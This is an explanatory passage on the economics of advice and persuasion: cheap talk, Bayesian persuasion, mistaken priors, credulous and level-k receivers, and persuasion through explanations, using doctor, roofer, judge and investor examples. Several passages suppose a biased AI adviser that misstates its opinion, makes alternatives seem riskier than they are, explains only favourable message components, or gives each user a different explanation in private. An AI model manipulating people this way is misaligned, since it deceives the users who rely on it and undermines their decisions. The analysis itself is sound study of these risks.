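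In Crawford and Sobel's model, ψ(a) = θ − a, so each unit of the drug lowers the patient's blood pressure by exactly one unit, and only the starting point θ is unknown. If the doctor names the dose that brings her blood pressure to b, she can add b to the dose and reach her own target. *Efficient Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander 2024), a set of slides on the same work, describes this as the patient inverting the mapping. The doctor foresees this, so he sends vague messages instead, like the roofer's.

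Aybas and Callander replace the straight line with a random path called *Brownian motion*. The patient knows her current blood pressure, ψ(0), but not what it would be at any other dose. Each extra unit of the drug changes it by a random amount with a negative average μ and variance σ². Changes over separate ranges of doses are independent. The doctor knows the whole path. If he reveals that dose r brings her blood pressure to b, she expects a dose x units higher to bring it to b + μx, with variance σ²x. She is therefore less certain about doses further above r.

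For example, let ψ(0) = 3, μ = −1 and σ² = 2, with no upper limit on the dose. If the patient chooses alone, her expected loss from dose a is (3 − a)² + 2a, which reaches its minimum of 5 at a dose of 2. She stops short of 3, the dose that would reach her target on average, because a higher dose is riskier.

Suppose the doctor's bias is 0.8 and he recommends the smallest dose that brings her to 0.8. Every smaller dose would leave her blood pressure higher, because otherwise he would have recommended that one. If she adds x to his dose, her expected loss is (0.8 − x)² + 2x, or 0.64 + 0.4x + x². This is lowest when x is 0, so she does as he says. She knows that he chose the dose to suit himself and that some higher dose would bring her exactly to her target, but she doesn't know which dose that is, and guessing is too risky.

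The doctor gets what he would have chosen with full authority over her treatment, so he has no reason to mislead her and can name a precise dose without revealing what he knows about the others. In Crawford and Sobel's game, by contrast, the action is on average the one that is best for the receiver.

The patient benefits from this too. If the homeowner could commit to following the roofer's recommendation, he would always name a figure five percentage points too high, and her expected loss would be at most 0.0025 instead of 0.016. She can't commit, because she would subtract the five points, and so the roofer stays vague. The patient doesn't know how to correct her doctor's figure, which gives him power over her but also lets him be precise.

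### What the receiver still gains

Following the doctor cuts the patient's expected loss from 5 to 0.64. The no-loss guarantee applies to her because she is a Bayesian who knows his strategy. How much she gains depends on his bias and on how unpredictable her response to the drug is.

When there is no upper limit on the dose, Aybas and Callander show that this equilibrium exists if and only if b is at most σ²/(2|μ|), which is 1 in the example. If the bias were 1.5, the patient would add 0.5 to the recommended dose and cut her expected loss from 2.25 to 2. The doctor would anticipate this and recommend less, and the arrangement would break down. The more unpredictable her response is, the more bias she will put up with. The table applies their formulas to the same patient with different values of σ²:

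| σ² | Largest bias she accepts | Expected loss if she ignores the doctor | Loss if she follows a doctor with that bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.44 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 8.75 | 6.25 |

In every row, she does better by following the doctor. But when her response is less predictable, her alternatives are worse, so a doctor can leave her with a much larger loss.

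An upper limit on the dose can give the doctor still more power. Her blood pressure may not fall as far as b at any permitted dose. He then recommends the dose that lowers it most, which is also the best dose for her. She can't tell from his recommendation whether this has happened, but if it has, any change would make things worse, so she has a further reason to leave the dose alone. Aybas and Callander prove that for any bias below ψ(0), the equilibrium exists if the range of actions is small enough. In one of their examples, the equilibrium exists only for biases up to 0.5 when the range is unlimited, but it can exist with a bias of 1.21 when the range is limited, even though the sender's ideal outcome is more likely than not to be available.

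The result does not depend on Brownian motion. Aybas and Callander also describe a receiver who chooses among whole-numbered actions and knows that her ideal action is either one or two steps above the one recommended. The recommended action gives an outcome of b, and a wrong guess gives 100b. If both possibilities are equally likely, her loss is b² if she follows the recommendation and 5,000b² on average if she guesses. The sender knows only slightly more than she does, but she still follows the recommendation because a wrong guess would be so much worse.

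The receiver does worst in a variant where outcomes tend to return to the status quo, so that an untried action is on average no better than doing nothing. The sender can then get the action he prefers with any bias below ψ(0). With a starting point of 3 and a bias of 2.9, the patient's loss would be at least 8.41 if she followed the doctor, compared with 9 if she did nothing. She is still better off listening, but the doctor's knowledge reduces her loss by at most 0.59.

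This is only one equilibrium of the game, and babbling is another. Aybas and Callander defend their choice with a test called announcement-proofness, which rules out equilibria that a sender could upset with a plain-language statement the receiver would have reason to believe. Every equilibrium that passes the test has the same outcome as theirs. As with the roofer, though, the test adds an assumption about how people talk.

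The chess pupil's position resembles the patient's. Hearing the best move from a much stronger player tells her little about the other moves, so she can't easily adjust his advice to suit herself. But the patient, unlike the pupil, knows exactly how risky it is to depart from the recommendation, because she knows μ and σ². If the patient believed that σ² was 4 when it was really 1, she would accept the recommendation of a doctor with a bias of 1.5 and lose 2.25, although adding one unit to his dose would have reduced her expected loss to 1.25. A doctor who wants her to follow his advice therefore has a reason to make the alternatives seem more unpredictable than they are. The model rules this out by assuming that she starts with the right probabilities and has considered every possible response to the drug.

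## What happens when adviser and receiver start from different beliefs?

If the patient overestimates how unpredictable her response to the drug is, she ends up worse off even though she reasons correctly, because she starts from the wrong probabilities. This cannot happen in the standard models, where both players have the same, correct prior.

### The common-prior assumption

Under the *common-prior assumption*, people disagree only because they have different information. The roofer and the homeowner disagree about her roof because he has inspected it. If she had seen everything he saw, she would believe what he believes.

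Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved a surprising consequence of the assumption. If two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. A fact is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson (quoted in Econlib, 2015) explain that a person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything they know. If a receiver shared a prior with an AI adviser, and their sincere opinions were common knowledge, she could not go on disagreeing with it. If the adviser already knew everything she knew, she would have to adopt its view. In practice, a biased adviser has reasons to misstate its opinion, so she may never learn what it is.

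Aumann defended the common prior assumption in a 1987 paper on correlated equilibrium, arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let tastes differ between people but not probabilities, when the standard theory of choice derives both separately for each person. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, add, following Eric Van den Steen, that Bayes' rule governs how people process new information but places almost no limits on where they should start. Even a common prior may not be enough for agreement. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) lists four further assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his theorem does not state, including that the shared prior is common knowledge and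 that both people update on it correctly.

Morris's objection seems hard to answer, but the no-loss guarantee does not depend on whether it is right. The guarantee requires the receiver's prior to be correct, whatever the adviser believes.

### When the receiver's prior is wrong

A manager decides which projects to adopt with advice from a consultant. The consultant can tell good projects from bad and earns a fee for each one adopted. One project in five is good, but the manager believes two in five are. She adopts a project if her posterior probability that it is good is at least 0.5. The consultant recommends every good project and two-thirds of the bad ones, and the manager knows how the consultant chooses what to recommend. After a recommendation, her posterior is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3) = 0.5, so she adopts the project.

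| Out of 150 projects | What she expects | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Good projects | 60 | 30 |
| Projects he recommends | 120 | 110 |
| Good ones among those he recommends | 60 | 30 |
| Right decisions if she ignores him and rejects everything | 90 | 120 |
| Right decisions if she follows him | 90 | 70 |

The receiver expects to be right 60% of the time with or without the advice, but the advice lowers her actual accuracy from 80% to about 47%. The no-loss guarantee therefore applies only to the accuracy she expects.

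The manager is unlikely to notice her mistake from the number of recommendations, because the adviser makes 110 and she expects 120. She would learn more from the results, since she expects half of the adopted projects to succeed and only 27% do. A manager who adopts dozens of projects and soon sees how they turn out will therefore find her mistake, but one who makes a single large decision won't.

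How much she loses depends on the direction of her error. Suppose the consultant always recommends as many bad projects as her belief allows:

| Her belief that a project is good | Bad projects he recommends | Projects she adopts | Her true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 29% | 91% |
| 0.2 (correct) | 25% | 40% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 43% | 54% | 66% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 73% | 47% |

Ignoring him would give her 80% in every row. If she is too optimistic, he needs little evidence to persuade her, and she ends up below 80%. If she is too pessimistic, he has to recommend more selectively, and she does better than she would with the correct belief. She gains only because he knows how pessimistic she is and adjusts. If he still recommended two-thirds of the bad projects to a manager whose belief was 0.1, she would ignore him and stay at 80%.

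The receiver's starting beliefs would not matter if the adviser recommended only the good projects. They do harm when his messages leave her unsure whether a project is good, because she then relies on them to judge it.

### Mistakes about where interests conflict

A receiver can also know how common each feature of the world is but be wrong about how the features are correlated. *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews* (Senkov and Kerman, 2025) studies a company that wants to continue a factory project only if it is profitable, and a sustainability consultant who wants it to continue only if it is sustainable. The consultant commits to a rule for recommending projects, as in Bayesian persuasion. The company knows that 30% of projects are profitable and 35% are sustainable, but it treats the two as unrelated.

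The first row below gives the paper's numbers. The second row is a variant with the same totals, in which profit and sustainability tend not to occur together. The company's beliefs are the same in both rows.

| | Sustainable and profitable | Sustainable but loss-making | Unsustainable but profitable | Unsustainable and loss-making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth in the paper's example | 15% | 20% | 15% | 50% |
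| Truth in the variant | 5% | 30% | 25% | 40% |
| What the company believes | 10.5% | 24.5% | 19.5% | 45.5% |

If the company in the paper's example knew the true figures, the consultant could recommend every sustainable project. For the company to follow her recommendations, she would also have to recommend 33% of the projects that are profitable but unsustainable. The company would then make the right decision 70% of the time, the same as if it terminated every project, and the consultant would get the decision she wants 95% of the time. But the company underestimates how often a sustainable project is also profitable, so it finds her recommendation less persuasive. She has to raise the 33% to 72%, which increases the company's accuracy to 75.8% and lowers her own success rate to 89.2%.

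In the variant, the company makes the opposite mistake and thinks 10.5% of projects are both sustainable and profitable when only 5% are. The consultant can now recommend 43% of the sustainable projects that would lose money and none of the unsustainable projects that would make money. The company is right only 62% of the time, so it would do better to terminate everything without asking her.

Senkov and Kerman prove that, in this setting, treating the two features as unrelated can harm the receiver only if it makes him overestimate how often he and the sender want the same thing, and can help him only if it makes him underestimate this. They also show that a sender who could freely change the receiver's prior before the conversation would minimize how often he expects their interests to conflict. A sender therefore has reason to influence the receiver's beliefs about their relationship before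 giving any advice.

### What each side expects from the conversation

Suppose the consultant in the project example thinks a project has a 0.2 probability of being good, the manager thinks the probability is 0.4, and both know they disagree. He expects to recommend 73.3% of projects. Her belief will rise to 0.5 when he recommends a project and fall to 0 when he doesn't. By his estimate, her belief will average 0.367, so he expects his advice to bring her closer to his view. She expects his belief to move closer to hers, rising on average from 0.2 to 0.218.

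Kartik and colleagues prove that, when there are two states, each party always expects evidence to move the other's belief, on average, toward his or her own prior but not past it. The more informative the evidence, the further each expects the other to move. If the evidence settles the question, each expects the other's belief to average exactly his or her own prior. Both therefore expect their disagreement to shrink. A particular message can still widen it. After a recommendation, for example, the manager's belief is 0.5 and the consultant's is 0.27, so the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.23.

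If the consultant's prior is correct, the manager's beliefs move toward the truth on average, but her decisions get much worse. Her decisions depend only on whether her belief reaches 0.5, and the consultant chose his rule to make that happen as often as possible. Checking only whether advice makes people's beliefs more accurate on average would miss this harm.

With three or more states, the theorem needs extra conditions, roughly that one party is consistently more optimistic and that better news always points to higher states. Alonso and Câmara give an example of what a sender can do when the second condition fails. A politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on her project. Its value to his agency is 1, 1.5 or 2, and his effort equals the value he expects. She gives these values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, so she expects 1.1. He gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, so he expects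 1.7. She expects the full truth to lower his effort to 1.1 on average, so she seems to have good reason to tell him nothing.

Instead she runs a pilot study that shows only whether the value is 1.5. If it is, he lowers his effort from 1.7 to 1.5. If it isn't, the value must be 1 or 2, and he raises his effort to 1.83 because he thinks 2 is five times as likely. He puts the probability of ruling out 1.5 at 0.6, so he expects his effort to average 1.7, the same as before the study. She puts that probability at 0.9, so she expects his effort to average 1.8, which is further from her own estimate of the value than 1.7 was. When he raises his effort to 1.83, she thinks the value is almost certainly 1.

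Alonso and Câmara take no position on whose prior is correct, but whether the study helps the bureaucrat depends on the answer. His payoff is the project's value times his effort, minus half the square of his effort. Under his own prior, the study raises his expected payoff slightly, from 1.445 to 1.458, so he would welcome it. Under the adviser's prior, it lowers his expected payoff by about a fifth, from 0.425 to 0.342.

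The disagreement does not give the politician any new kinds of influence. If both understand how the study works and neither has ruled out any state, her belief after each result determines his. His new probability for a state is proportional to hers multiplied by the ratio of his prior to hers for that state. She gains because she expects the results that raise his effort to occur more often than he expects them to.

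Alonso and Câmara show that such bets are available for nearly every pair of priors if there are at least three states and the receiver's action depends only on the value he expects. The sender can then gain from some experiment even if she wants the receiver to do as badly as possible. Under a common prior, the politician could gain nothing from any study.

There are exceptions when there are only two states. Suppose the conflict of interest is strong enough that the sender's and receiver's preferred actions always move in opposite directions as they become more confident of the high state. Any result that makes one of them more confident of that state makes the other more confident too, so the receiver always responds in the way the sender dislikes, and she does best to reveal nothing.

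Alonso and Câmara also prove that a sender with a different prior behaves exactly like one who shares the receiver's prior but has different aims. The equivalent sender's payoff in each state is the original sender's payoff multiplied by the ratio of the original sender's prior probability of that state to the receiver's. An adviser who wants what the receiver wants but starts from other beliefs can therefore choose the same messages as a biased adviser. So a receiver who is satisfied that the adviser means well still doesn't know whether it will tell her what she needs.

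### When the receiver has ruled out the truth

All these receivers give some probability to every state. An adviser who knows much more than the receiver will often know of possibilities that she has never considered or has dismissed. She gives these possibilities zero probability, and Bayes' rule cannot raise that probability. If the evidence excludes every state she had allowed for, the rule divides zero by zero and gives no answer.

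Galperti (2015), in *Hide or Surprise?*, models a receiver who responds to such a surprise by replacing his worldview with one that can explain the evidence, then applying Bayes' rule to the new one. Until a surprise occurs, he keeps his old worldview, however poorly it fits the evidence. Like the prosecutor, the sender commits in advance to an investigation. She has to decide which unconsidered possibilities to reveal and which to conceal.

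In Galperti's example, a lawyer wants the largest possible damages award for her client. She believes the true damage is $0, $1,000, $2,000 or $3,000, with probabilities 0.35, 0.4, 0.15 and 0.1. The judge wants to award the exact amount but believes that only $0 and $2,000 are possible, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. If the evidence rules out both amounts, he switches to the lawyer's probabilities.

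The lawyer can conceal a $1 damage with evidence that a $2 damage would also produce, but very rarely. Since the judge has never considered $1, he becomes certain of $2. She can conceal a $3 damage the same way, but her client then loses $1. To get $3, she has to surprise the judge with evidence that rules out both $0 and $2.

Her best plan combines the two. She surprises the judge with the same evidence in every $3 case and a quarter of the $1 cases. He then thinks $1 and $3 equally likely and awards $3. She passes off the remaining $1 cases as $2. When the damage really is $0 or $2, she does what the prosecutor does and wins $2 in as many cases as Bayes' rule permits. The average awards below are Galperti's, and the last column follows from his probabilities.

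| The lawyer's treatment of $1 and $3 cases | Average award | How often the judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| She presents no evidence in any case | $0 | 35% |
| She always conceals them | $1.60 | 35% |
| She never conceals them | $1.50 | 75% |
| She conceals some and surprises with others | $1.80 | 45% |

The judge expects to be right 70% of the time under every plan, and he never expects a surprise. The lawyer can keep him in his old worldview in every case, but she can get him to abandon it only in the half of cases where it is wrong.

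A broader view would not necessarily protect the judge. Galperti shows by example that a sender may prefer a receiver who shares her richer understanding, and the court case is another example. If the judge had started with the lawyer's probabilities, the lawyer could have raised the average award to $2.05, and the judge would have been right only 40% of the time. The lawyer can more easily move an open-minded judge from $1 to $2 or $3 than prove to a stubborn one that both of his hypotheses are false.

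The result also depends on which worldview the judge turns to next. In the online appendix of *Persuasion*, the published version of the work, Galperti models a receiver who has several fallback worldviews and tries them in order. If the judge's second worldview allows for $3 but not $1, the lawyer can pass off every $1 case as a $3 case, and her average rises to $2.10. If it allows for $1 but not $3, evidence that fits both convinces him only of $1, and her best possible average is $1.70. An adviser therefore gains a good deal if it can predict which explanation a person will turn to after a surprise.

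These figures rest on an assumption about how people respond to events they had thought impossible, which Bayesian theory does not specify. The abstract of *Persuasion* (Galperti, 2019) cites evidence that people are often reluctant to change their worldviews, which fits a receiver who keeps his for as long as he can. That evidence does not establish which worldview he would adopt next.

The appendix also compares a receiver who has ruled out a state with one who thinks it very unlikely. There are two states, which the sender considers equally likely. The receiver can take a cautious action that gives him a utility of 1 in either state, or he can bet on one of the states and get 2 if he is right and −1 if he is wrong. Whichever state is true, the sender most prefers the cautious action, then a bet on the first state, then a bet on the second.

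If a receiver gives the second state no chance, evidence can only leave him certain of the first state or, if it rules that out, certain of the second. The sender cannot make him hedge, so she tells him nothing and he bets on the first state. If her probabilities are right, he earns 0.5 on average. A receiver who gives the second state a 1% chance will hedge if the evidence is strong enough. The sender provides that evidence to steer him toward the action she wants, but on the same probabilities he still earns 1.49 on average, almost three times as much as the receiver who was certain.

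## What happens when the receiver does not know how the adviser chooses its messages?

A receiver with the right prior can still misread a message, because the correct inference depends on how likely the sender is to send it in each state. Suppose the judge still believes that the investigation flags only three-sevenths of innocent defendants, but it really flags everybody. She computes a 50% probability of guilt each time, so she convicts all 100 defendants and gets 30 verdicts right, when she would have got 70 right by ignoring the evidence and acquitting everyone.

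The receiver's prior of 0.3 and her arithmetic are both correct, but the no-loss guarantee also requires her to know the sender's real strategy. If she hears many cases, she might notice that every result is "guilty" when she expected only 60% to be.

### Taking the adviser at its word

The simplest mistake is to believe that the sender tells the truth. In *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) study receivers who make this mistake, whom they call credulous or naive. If the roofer says that 45% of the roof has rotted, a credulous owner replaces 45% of it.

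If a roofer knows that the owner will believe any figure he gives, he adds his bias of 0.05 to the truth. She then loses 0.0025, the same as if she had committed to following his advice, while a rational owner loses 0.016 in the best equilibrium.

The table compares the two at other biases. In the table, the roofer can report more than 100% rot and the owner can act on it, so the credulous loss is exactly b². On a real roof, it would be slightly lower. The last column shows what happens if the owner lets the roofer decide but sets a limit.

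| Bias b | Rational receiver, best equilibrium | Credulous receiver | Adviser decides, up to a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |
| 0.40 | 0.0833 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 |

*The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani 2000) shows that in this example a credulous receiver does better than a rational one whenever cheap talk would convey any information. If the best equilibrium has N messages, the rational receiver's loss exceeds the credulous receiver's loss of b² by 1/(12N²) + (N² − 4)b²/3, which is positive once N is at least 2. At biases between 0.25 and 0.289, a rational owner can learn nothing, but a credulous one still does better than she would by ignoring the roofer. Above 0.289, which is 1/(2√3), her loss of b² is greater than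 the loss of 1/12 she would have if she ignored him.

When the roofer's bias is small, a credulous owner does well because he has no reason to be vague with her. She has in effect handed him the decision, which economists call *delegation*. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, proves more generally that a principal should let a better-informed agent decide, rather than ask for his advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes her worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

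Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) point out in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* that Dessein's theorem assumes the agent's bias is common knowledge. If the conflict of interest depends on something only the agent knows, messages can become more informative, and either delegation or communication can be better for the principal. The same can happen if the principal has private information. Someone who consults an AI system usually has some private information and is usually unsure of the system's bias, so the theorem does not settle whether she should defer to it.

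Delegation and credulity also differ in what the receiver knows. An owner who delegates has judged that the roofer's bias, b, is small enough, and she can limit what he may do. Ottaviani, following Bengt Holmström, shows that the best limit in this example lets the adviser choose any action up to 1 − b. For every bias below 1/2, this is better for the owner than either listening to him or ignoring him, but she needs to know b to set the limit. A credulous owner believes that b is zero, so she sets no limit and follows a roofer with a bias of 0.4 as readily as one with a bias of 0.05.

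### When only some receivers are credulous

A sender often can't tell who will believe him. Suppose a fraction α of owners are credulous, the rest are rational, and the roofer does not know which kind he is talking to. Kartik and colleagues show that if there is no upper limit on what he can report, there is an equilibrium in which he overstates the rot by b/α, where b is his bias. With a bias of 0.05, he adds ten points if half the owners are credulous and fifty if only a tenth are.

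The roofer stops there because exaggerating further would help him with rational owners exactly as much as it would hurt him with credulous ones. A rational owner knows his rule, subtracts b/α and replaces the correct share of the roof, which is less than the roofer wants. If he adds another point, she still subtracts b/α, so she replaces another point and he gains. A credulous owner already replaces more than the roofer wants, so adding another point hurts him.

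The rational owner therefore learns the exact state, which she could not do if everyone were rational. The credulous owner is worse off as a result. Her loss is (b/α)², which is 0.01 when half the owners are credulous and 0.25 when a tenth are. The larger loss is three times what she would lose by ignoring the roofer. Each owner who learns to interpret the roofer's messages correctly increases the loss of those who remain credulous.

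Kartik and colleagues apply a version of this model to financial analysts. An analyst who speaks to a whole market cares about the average response. Under the same rule, that average is (1 − α)θ + α(θ + b/α) = θ + b, which is exactly what he wants, whatever α is. If all investors were rational, his firm would gain by removing the conflict of interest, because the conflict would only destroy information. When some investors are credulous, the firm gains by keeping the conflict, so Kartik and colleagues see a case for rules that make banks separate research from investment banking.

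These results change when reports have an upper limit, as in Ottaviani and Squintani's *Naive audience and communication bias* (2006). The sender then reveals low states exactly, but he has no room to exaggerate high ones, so he reports only which interval they fall in, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. As the share of credulous receivers falls, the range of states he reveals exactly shrinks. Ottaviani and Squintani conclude that warning naive receivers about biased advice can reduce the information they get, while reducing the bias increases it.

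### Seeing partly through the adviser

Most people don't believe everything they are told, but they can't solve for an equilibrium either. Economists often model them with *level-k* reasoning, in which each player thinks a limited number of steps ahead. Crawford (2003) applied the idea to players who announce their intended moves in a version of matching pennies. Kartik and colleagues credit him with the first analysis of how bounded rationality affects communication.

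In the roofing example, a level-0 roofer tells the truth and a level-0 owner believes him. A level-1 roofer exploits the level-0 owner by adding b to his figure, and a level-1 owner expects this and subtracts b. A level-2 roofer adds 2b, and so on. A level-j owner who meets a level-k roofer replaces (k − j)b too much, and her loss is the square of that amount. At a bias of 0.05, an owner three levels behind the roofer loses 0.0225, which is more than she would lose in the best equilibrium. An owner six levels behind loses 0.09 and would do better to ignore him.

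However, a roofer who understands the owner has no reason to go six levels beyond her. He wants her to replace five points too much, so he goes exactly one level further than her, and she loses 0.0025 whatever her level. A far smarter adviser that predicts her perfectly therefore leaves her no worse off than delegating the decision would. She loses more only if the adviser overestimates how suspicious she is. This is reassuring when the bias is small, but at a bias of 0.4 she loses 0.16, about twice what she would lose by ignoring the adviser.

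*Cursed equilibrium*, which Eyster and Rabin introduced in 2005, describes a different mistake. A cursed player correctly predicts how often others take each action but underestimates how much their actions depend on what they know. A cursed receiver's belief is χ times her prior plus 1 − χ times the correct posterior, where χ is between 0 and 1 and measures the size of the mistake. If χ is 0.5 and the roofer says "bad", the owner replaces 61.7% of the roof, halfway between the 50% she would replace without advice and the 73.3% that is best given the message. Her expected loss in the three-message equilibrium rises from 0.016 to 0.033.

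This is still well below 0.083, and the no-loss guarantee holds even when the receiver is cursed. Her action is the best one for a mixture of her prior and the correct posterior, so it does at least as well as the default action under that mixture. No action beats the default under the prior, so hers must do at least as well as the default under the correct posterior. Unless χ is 1, in which case she learns nothing, she therefore does at least as well after every message as she would by ignoring it.

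A cursed receiver can still do much worse than a rational one. For example, a fully cursed buyer of tiles infers nothing from a missing certificate and so overpays for uncertified tiles. The argument also assumes that the cursed receiver's belief is partly based on the correct posterior, so she must already know a good deal about the adviser's strategy. Still, the argument suggests that reading too little into a message is safer than reading too much into it.

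### When the adviser explains its own messages

A receiver who doesn't know what a message means can ask someone, but often only the sender or the sender's ally is available. In *Strategic Interpretations*, Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen (2019) model a message that has several components. A "dictionary" gives the receiver accurate statistics about some of them. She can't interpret the rest, and she draws no conclusion from which components the dictionary covers.

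They illustrate the idea with an employee who will work hard only if he is confident enough of promotion. The general manager speaks to him and shakes his hand, and the human resources manager then explains what the general manager's words or handshake mean. Suppose 30 of 90 employees will be promoted, and each works hard only if he thinks his chance is at least 50%. The general manager gives the 30 who will be promoted warm words and a warm handshake. Of the other 60, half get warm words and a cold handshake, and half get cold words and a warm handshake.

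The human resources manager explains only a warm component. She might say, truthfully, that the general manager uses warm words with everyone he promotes and with half of those he doesn't. An employee who has heard warm words then puts his chance of promotion at 30/(30 + 30), or 50%. The same calculation applies to the handshake, so all 90 work hard. Without any explanation, none of them would work hard, and 60 would make the right choice instead of 30.

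Here every employee ends up at 50%. The prosecutor could not do this with a rational receiver. If she starts at a probability of 1/3, he can bring her to 50% in at most two-thirds of cases, because her possible beliefs after hearing him must average to her prior. None of the statistics is false, but employees who got a cold handshake never learn that it proves they will not be promoted.

With more components, this works from even lower priors. With an even number K of components, the sender makes half of them favourable in each bad case and explains only those. There are S ways to choose which half, so any particular favourable pattern appears in every good case but in only one in S bad cases. A receiver who needs 50% confidence to accept therefore always accepts if her prior is at least 1/(1 + S). The last column gives the threshold when the dictionary can explain only one component.

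| Components | Patterns S | Lowest prior at which she always accepts | If only one component can be explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 6 | 14.3% | 20.0% |
| 6 | 20 | 4.8% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 252 | 0.4% | 9.1% |

The receiver accepts whatever happens, so the sender gains nothing by departing from the plan and doesn't need the prosecutor's power to commit. Eliaz and colleagues acknowledge that as K grows, it becomes unrealistic for a sender to have a separate dataset ready for every pattern. This objection is fair when the sender is a human spokesperson, but weaker when it is an AI system that can analyse its own past answers.

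Eliaz and colleagues show that the sender still designs its messages for receivers who do not know its whole strategy whenever the fraction λ of rational receivers, who do know it, is below 1 − 1/S. With two components, at least half the receivers must be rational before the sender stops doing this, and with ten, at least 99.6% must be. While the sender designs its messages for the others, the rational receivers learn the truth exactly if the prior is at or below the threshold in the table, as the rational homeowners do.

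The employee's mistake is to ignore the part of the message he can't read. He would be safe if he had statistics on words and handshakes together. Suspicion about the human resources manager's choice of dictionary would not help him, because the manager explains words as often in good cases as in bad ones, and the same is true of handshakes.

### When the adviser explains the evidence

An adviser can also persuade someone without telling her any new facts, by offering an explanation of facts she already has. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study a receiver who can't think of explanations herself but can judge how well they fit. The *fit* of an explanation is the probability it gives to the observed data, given her prior over the states. She adopts the best-fitting explanation she has heard.

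In their main example, an investor considers an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. By default, she correctly assumes that all his startups have the same chance of success. Before seeing his record, she considers every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely, so his record leads her to give the next startup a 4/7 (57%) chance of success. The adviser then tells her that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure and that only the last three startups count. This raises her prediction to 4/5 (80%).

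The false explanation also fits the record better. Under the true explanation, the probability of this exact record is 1/60, or 1.7%. Under the false one, it is 1/3 × 1/4, or 8.3%, because a run of failures and a run of successes are each fairly likely.

Requiring a good fit does restrict the adviser, because an explanation that makes the data unsurprising gives the receiver less reason to change her mind. By Bayes' rule, an explanation can multiply the probability of any state by at most 1 divided by its fit. Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe a basketball player who makes one free throw. If the ordinary view gives this a 70% chance, no explanation that fits at least as well can raise the probability that he is the next LeBron James by a factor of more than about 1.4. The investor's default gives her data a probability of 1/60, so the limit for her is a factor of 60. Receivers are therefore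 easiest to mislead about long, mostly random records, such as financial market data, and extra data can make the problem worse.

A shorter record shows how the adviser can leave the investor worse off on average. Suppose there are only two past startups, and she can pay 0.6 for a stake that returns 1 if the next one succeeds. Without the adviser, she invests only after two successes, when the true chance of another is 75%. This happens a third of the time and earns her 0.05 on average. After a failure followed by a success, the true chance is 50%, but the adviser can tell her that only the latest startup counts. That explanation fits the record better than counting both startups (a likelihood of 1/4 against 1/6) and raises her prediction to 67%, so she invests and loses 0.1 on average. This happens a sixth of the time and reduces her overall average gain from 0.05 to 0.033.

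She already had the true explanation, so hearing it from someone else would not have helped her. Competition among advisers does not reliably help either. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that it favours explanations that fit the data too well, which leave receivers close to their priors and unresponsive to real evidence. They also find that an adviser persuades more people if it can give each a different explanation in private, and people ordinarily consult AI systems in private.

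The investor goes wrong because she has no prior over explanations. The adviser could have placed the change after any of the first four startups, and chose where to place it after seeing the record. If she had beforehand given no change a 90% chance and split the other 10% equally among the four possible changes, Bayes' rule would have given her 61% instead of 80%. But she would have had to think of all four changes herself, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people rely on experts because they can't do this. Their main conclusions still hold if the receiver is more sceptical of biased advisers, or averages over explanations instead of choosing one.

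*Strategic communication of narratives* (Bauch and Foerster, 2024) assumes that the receiver knows the adviser's aims, which gives her more protection. The adviser knows which explanation is true, and the receiver treats its choice of explanation as cheap talk. She has no probabilities for the explanations, so she needs a rule for acting without them, such as relying on the explanation that fits best. In equilibrium, the adviser groups explanations by the actions they support and reveals only which group contains the true one, much as the roofer reports intervals of rot.

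Bauch and Foerster find that the adviser can mislead this receiver in fewer cases than a naive one. But knowing the adviser's aims does not always protect her. Suppose the only possible explanations of the five startups are the two above, and the adviser wants her prediction to be 15 points too high. When the true figure is 57%, it wants her to predict 72%, which is closer to 80% than to 57%, so it claims that the entrepreneur changed. She knows that it would claim this in either case, so she learns nothing from the claim. But if she then relies on the explanation that fits the data best, she still predicts 80%. If the adviser wanted her prediction to be only 5 points too high, it would tell her the truth.

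They also find that the receiver sometimes prefers to be naive. A wary receiver forces the adviser to put many explanations into one group, which destroys information that both could have used. For a similar reason, the credulous homeowner does better than the rational one when the bias is small.

### Learning the strategy from experience

Even a perfect Bayesian who has consulted the same adviser many times may be unable to work out its strategy from its messages alone. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) studies receivers who are unsure both of the state and of whether the sender wants them to act correctly. A hostile sender can send the messages that a friendly one would send in a different state, so receivers may still disagree about the state after infinitely many messages.

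For example, a friendly adviser might give a favourable report on a sound fund 80% of the time and on an unsound fund 20% of the time, while a hostile adviser does the reverse. After years in which 80% of the reports are favourable, a client knows that either the adviser is friendly and the fund is sound, or the adviser is hostile and the fund is unsound. Favourable reports are equally frequent in both cases, so more reports can't help her tell which is true.

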